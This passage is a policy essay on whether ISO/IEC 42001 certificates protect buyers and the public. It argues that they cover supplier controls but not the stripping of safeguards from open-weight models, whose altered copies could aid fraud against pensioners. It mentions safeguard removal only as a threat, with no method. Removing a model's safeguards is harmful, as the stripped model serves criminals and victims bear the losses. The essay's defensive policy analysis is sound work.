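### The best defence of compliance

A bank buying a customer-service assistant needs to know that the supplier is running the model it claims to run, that nobody has tampered with it, and that an employee hasn't swapped in a model from a hobbyist's page. Inventories, provenance checks and supplier controls all help with these risks, which are cases B and C. If a certificate gets a supplier to use these measures, the bank is safer.

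The bank has little reason to ask whether a stranger could remove the safeguards from another copy of the same model. The stranger might use that copy to defraud the bank's customers, but a different model would work just as well, and the bank wouldn't prevent the fraud by refusing to buy from this supplier. On this view, critics who complain that certificates don't stop people from removing safeguards privately are faulting the certificates for something they were never meant to do.

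Much of the compliance advice is sound. BSI, a British standards and certification body, says ISO/IEC 42001 covers models, datasets and pipelines, all of which companies must identify. Elevate Consult, a consultancy, describes evaluating suppliers when they start work and monitoring their models afterwards. Companies that do this properly should catch some stripped and altered models, and the Israeli results suggest that ordinary precautions help. None of the certifiers and consultants discussed here advertises ISO/IEC 42001 as protection against someone stripping a published model.

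Some firms promise more than an audited process. KPMG (2026) says that certification can help people trust a company's AI management system "and the related outputs", though the audit needn't have examined those outputs. In the same passage, KPMG Canada, which holds the certificate itself, says that the validation applies within a defined scope. Elevate Consult makes a stronger claim, that certification "proves that governance structures work beyond paper". The hospital research suggests that outsiders find it hard to know whether such structures work in practice.

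Certifiers also say openly that reassurance is part of the product. BSI invites companies to "reassure stakeholders", warns that those without structured AI oversight may lose business, and says that certification protects their competitive position and reputation. A careful company can fairly want credit for its care, but a careless one with the same certificate gets the same credit unless buyers ask for the scope and the test results. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes a partial remedy for AI that controls physical machines such as robotaxis. Assessors would leave each audit finding unchanged and add a separate judgement about the system's security.

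### Buyers' risks and the public's

The defence holds for buyers because it counts only their losses. Huwyler's taxonomy is also explicitly limited to a company's own losses, which it sorts into confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal and reputational harm. Suppose a developer publishes a model, someone removes its safeguards, and the altered copy helps a gang steal €10 million from pensioners. If there is a 1 percent chance that a court makes the developer cover the loss, the developer's expected legal cost is €100,000, even though the pensioners lost €10 million.

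Buyers have no commercial reason to correct this, because they don't bear the loss either. A developer could have excellent controls over its hosted service, satisfy every corporate customer, and still publish an open-weight model whose safeguards can be removed in an hour. More demand for certificates would improve the hosted service but not the open-weight model. Large buyers could change this by requiring suppliers to provide tampering test results for their open-weight models. Governments have the best reason to do so, since they buy a lot of software and are responsible for public safety.

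Certificates might even make it slightly harder for victims to win in court. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a work on the law and economics of AI, explains that a certified management system can serve as evidence of due care in a negligence suit. A developer sued by the pensioners could therefore cite its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if nobody had tested the model with its safeguards removed, so the pensioners' lawyers should ask for that test.
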